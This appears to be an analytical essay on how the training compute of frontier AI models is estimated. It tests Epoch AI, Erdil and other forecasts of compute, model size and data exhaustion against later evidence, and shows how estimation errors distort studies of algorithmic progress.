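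Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, based on investment and on how developers divide their compute among models. If both dates mean the start of the year, the count would have to double roughly every 11 months. The 2026 date has arrived, but the accuracy of that projection is hard to judge.

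On Epoch AI's list of the largest models from around mid-2025, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have training compute estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch thought that Claude Opus 4 had probably used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could be above or below that threshold. An estimate for GPT-4.5 based on its benchmark scores is below the threshold, but one based on its chips is above it. Several other candidates, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate. Depending on how someone treated these cases, the number of models above the threshold could have been one or at least five.

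### When the newest leaders are missing

The notable models without a compute figure are mostly frontier models, according to Ritchie. Their absence can make growth look too fast as well as too slow.

An invented example shows both effects. In four successive years, the leading models use 1, 4, 16 and 64 units of compute. In the fifth year, one leading model uses 64 units and another uses 1,024. A line fitted to all six models gives growth of exactly 4-fold a year. The fitted growth falls to 3.0-fold if the larger fifth-year model has no estimate, and rises to 5.3-fold if the smaller one has none.

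Leaving out models whose compute is hard to estimate could lower or raise the trend. Nesov suspects that Anthropic's largest models of 2026 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and leaving out models that large would lower the trend. But outsiders can estimate compute most easily when a company publicizes its chips, as xAI did with Grok-3, and those models may have used more compute than their rivals. Anthropic said that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so leaving those out could raise the trend.

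The models trained with the most compute also aren't always the best. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that the compute of the largest training runs had been growing 5-fold a year, yet most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute. Growth of 5-fold a year would have meant a 56-fold increase over that period, while even a threefold increase is only 1.6-fold a year. A forecast of the best models' compute based on the growth of the largest training runs would have been far too high.

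### GPT-5 and GPT-6

GPT-5 broke the trend even more clearly. OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered GPT, according to Epoch AI, but OpenAI probably used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier.

Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made it useful to put more compute into post-training. Epoch estimated that these methods could cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of 10. For example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and still $2 million on post-training. Epoch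 warned that the factor of 10 comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't use the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5 because that would have required more experiments, compute and high-quality training data, and competition had left it short of time. The company therefore scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

The claim about GPT-5 is an inference, since OpenAI hasn't published the compute for either model. A smaller model doesn't always use less compute. A model with 250 billion active parameters trained on 300 trillion tokens would take 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, near the top of the chip-based range for GPT-4.5. But 300 trillion tokens is about seven times the highest count that any recent open-weight developer in the earlier comparison reported, so Epoch's account is more likely.

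A simple trend forecast of GPT-5's training compute did badly. On the prediction-market page *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, a commenter started from Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and assumed that frontier compute doubled every five months. GPT-5 was due four to seven months after Grok-3, so the commenter expected about 10²⁷ FLOP. If GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, that forecast was at least 1.8 times the true figure based on the top of GPT-4.5's chip-based range, or at least 16 times based on its benchmark-based estimate. Under the market's rules, if OpenAI publishes no number, the first credible estimate in a named database decides the result, so people were partly betting on what an estimator would write.

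Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. Developers were increasing post-training compute by perhaps a factor of 10 every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1 percent of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. OpenAI was also adding chips. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, though it said that shortages of data or of tasks for reinforcement learning could hinder this.

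This prediction appears to have come true, since Epoch's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 1.7 times the top of the chip-based range for GPT-4.5. The comparison isn't conclusive, because if the Astra estimate were three times too high, the true figure would fall within GPT-4.5's range.

The hardware is better evidence. The 100,000 or so Blackwell chips in Astra's run were about as fast as 250,000 H100s. Epoch estimated that GPT-4.5 had used at most 100,000 H100s for at most 165 days. With the same utilization and number format, Astra's run would have passed that upper limit on compute in about 66 days.

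Epoch predicted the direction correctly, which is easier than predicting the amount. If Epoch's estimates are right, Astra used about 45 times as much compute as GPT-4. The old rule of a 100-fold increase per generation would have put GPT-5 at 100 times GPT-4's compute, already more than Astra's, and GPT-6 at 10,000 times.

### Erdil's predictions about model size

Forecasts of model size are harder to check than forecasts of compute, because even the starting point is usually an estimate. In the December 2024 article, Erdil noted that if models had kept growing as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, they would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by then.

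That extrapolation depends heavily on the leaked size of GPT-4. If parameter counts grew from 175 billion to 1.8 trillion in 33 months and continued at the same rate for another 21, they would reach about 8 trillion. If GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters, as Semafor reported, the same calculation gives 3 trillion. A 1.8-fold difference in the estimate becomes a 2.6-fold difference in the forecast because the error changes both the starting point and the growth rate.

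Erdil expected model sizes to resume only part of their earlier growth and made two predictions. First, Erdil gave an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models, meaning GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. These models were probably due in the first half of 2025. The table compares the available sizes with GPT-4's leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Larger than GPT-4? |
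|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 3 trillion (Musk) | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 300 billion, later 3 trillion (Thompson); 4.1 trillion (Li, first version) | Probably |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 trillion (Thompson) | Probably |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 billion (Li); at least 405 billion (Nikolić) | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2 trillion, later 3.0 trillion (Li) | Unclear |

The evidence favours Erdil, but Grok-3 is the only model here whose size comes from its developer. In late 2025, someone using Thompson's table would have taken GPT-5 to be a sixth the size of GPT-4 and counted it as evidence against the prediction. By June 2026, someone using the same table would have counted it as evidence in favour, although OpenAI had disclosed nothing in between.

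The second prediction gave a 60 percent chance that frontier models would grow by less than a factor of 10 in the three years after the new generation's release. It can't be scored until 2028, but so far it looks likely to come true. Thompson lists Claude Mythos Preview at 10 trillion parameters, 3.3 times the size of Grok-3.

Estimates of this quality might not settle the question even in 2028. If the starting and final sizes each have a 90 percent range of a factor of 3 either way, and the errors are independent, the range for their ratio is a factor of 4.7 either way. An apparent 3.3-fold increase could then reflect anything from a slight decrease to a 16-fold increase.

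### When public text runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the total stock of public text written by people. It projected that datasets would match the stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued, or slightly earlier if developers overtrained their models by using more tokens per parameter than is optimal for training compute alone.

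Developers now overtrain heavily, which would favour an early date, but the forecast isn't due until 2032 and also depends on the current size of datasets. If datasets double every eight months, as Stanford's AI Index estimated, then by the date-shift formula the fivefold gap between Epoch AI's and Thompson's token counts for gpt-oss-120b would alone shift the forecast by about 19 months.

Outsiders may also struggle to tell whether the forecast came true. A developer could use up the public text unnoticed, because its published total might include repeated passes over the same text, images or text written by other models. A dataset could also grow larger than the stock of public human text while leaving much of that text out. Villalobos and colleagues suggested synthetic data and more efficient use of data as ways to keep improving models after the text runs out, and developers already use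 both. Checking the forecast would therefore require the number of unique, human-written tokens in each dataset, which developers rarely publish.

### Measuring progress in training methods

Researchers also use these compute figures to measure how much of AI's progress comes from better methods, so errors in the figures affect those measurements as well as forecasts of compute. Overestimating a model's compute makes its developer's methods look less efficient, because the model seems to have needed more compute for the same score.

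Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. (This is Neil Thompson of MIT, not Alan D. Thompson, who runs the tracker.) They fitted this relationship to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

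The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the score to its distance from 100 percent, after an adjustment for guessing. The period effect measures progress shared by all developers, the developer effect measures a company's own advantage, and the model effect is whatever remains. If a model's compute figure is too high, the formula predicts too high a score, and one of the other effects must fall to compensate.

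The researchers converted each effect into an equivalent amount of compute. Shared progress over the period had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. Microsoft got as much from its compute as small developers would have got from about 60 times more. For the best-scoring models, the researchers attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute, and they concluded that no company was likely to stay in the lead without a great deal of it.

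For 16 models, including large closed ones, Mertens and colleagues used figures from Alan Thompson's tracker, which they acknowledged were very uncertain. One was GPT-4.5, the top scorer in the last period, which they entered at 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4.0 × 10²⁷), 62 times Epoch's benchmark-based estimate. The rule of six gives the same figure for 5.4 trillion parameters and 114 trillion tokens, which were Thompson's original estimates for GPT-5. If the GPT-4.5 figure was calculated from those estimates, it also treats all the parameters as active.

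With this figure, GPT-4.5 looks very inefficient. The log-odds rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, to GPT-4.5. The formula attributes 2.9 to compute, more than the entire rise, and fits the actual score only with a negative model effect of 1.3. The table shows the results for other estimates, with the rest of the formula unchanged.

| Source of the GPT-4.5 estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Change due to compute | Change due to model effect |
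|---|---|---|---|
| Figure used in the study | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | +2.9 | −1.3 |
| Chips and time, high end | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | +2.2 | −0.6 |
| Chips and time, low end | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | +1.7 | −0.1 |
| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | +1.5 | +0.1 |

With either of the two lowest figures, the apparent inefficiency almost disappears. Compute is still the largest contributor in every row, but in the last row it accounts for 60 percent of the improvement rather than more than 100 percent. The chip-based rows are better evidence because using a benchmark-based figure here is circular.

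Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models as a check. DeepSeek-V3 became the top scorer, and they again found compute to be the main driver at the frontier. But they entered DeepSeek-V3 at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure the rule of six gives for its total parameters. For its active parameters, the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, about 18 times lower. Using the lower figure would cut the contribution of compute from 1.5 to roughly 0.5, less than the 0.7 from shared progress.

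The figures in the appendix table with this result are also inconsistent. The table gives a total change of 2.5, but the four parts add up to 1.2, and the two models' scores imply 1.8. The check therefore doesn't support the claim that compute explains nearly all progress at the frontier.

The broader result that developers differ in efficiency is more reliable, because most of the 809 models are open-weight and their sizes are known. It is less reliable for the companies whose figures come from the tracker. If every compute figure for OpenAI were three times too high, OpenAI's true efficiency would be about three times what the study found.

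Drift would also distort estimates of the rate of progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Much of that period came before developers stopped publishing their figures. If someone repeated the study on newer models and the compute estimates drifted from correct to three times too high over three years, true halving every eight months would look like halving every 12. If the estimates drifted to a third of the true value instead, it would look like halving every six.

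### Chip supply as a check

Chip supply offers a separate check on how fast training compute can grow, because Epoch AI measures it from chip sales rather than from estimates for particular models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. This is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

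Figures for individual sites point to similar rates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers also doubled every nine months, using data on more than 500 systems that covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of total capacity. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. This record is a better guide to the largest training runs, at least those that use only one site.

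These rates are all below the 4.3-fold growth in training compute, partly because the 4.3-fold figure goes back to 2010, while the chip figures cover only recent years. Developers can also make training compute grow faster than the chip supply for a while by training for longer, using shorter number formats or giving a larger share of their chips to one run. The gap is a reason to suspect that recent growth is slower than the long-run trend or that the estimates have drifted upward, but it doesn't prove either.

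OpenAI's largest training run can't grow faster than its total supply of chips indefinitely. The chips in GPT-6 Astra's run were equivalent to about 15 percent of OpenAI's total. If OpenAI's chips grow 2.5-fold a year and the compute for its largest run grows 4.3-fold, with the same run length and number format, the run will need every chip the company has by early 2030. If the chips grow 3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports for OpenAI's compute spending, that date moves to about the end of 2031. Anyone who extends the 4.3-fold trend well beyond these dates needs to explain where the extra compute would come from.

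Total capacity can't determine the size of any one training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that includes research, training and serving users. OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments and training runs, was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, but that year it probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Someone who forecast GPT-5's training compute from the growth in that budget would have expected an increase, which was probably wrong.

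Anthropic is an even more extreme case. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Data Insights*. If all of that had paid for H100s at $2 an hour, running at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit format, the chips could have performed about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is enough for around 70 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, yet Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released that year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.
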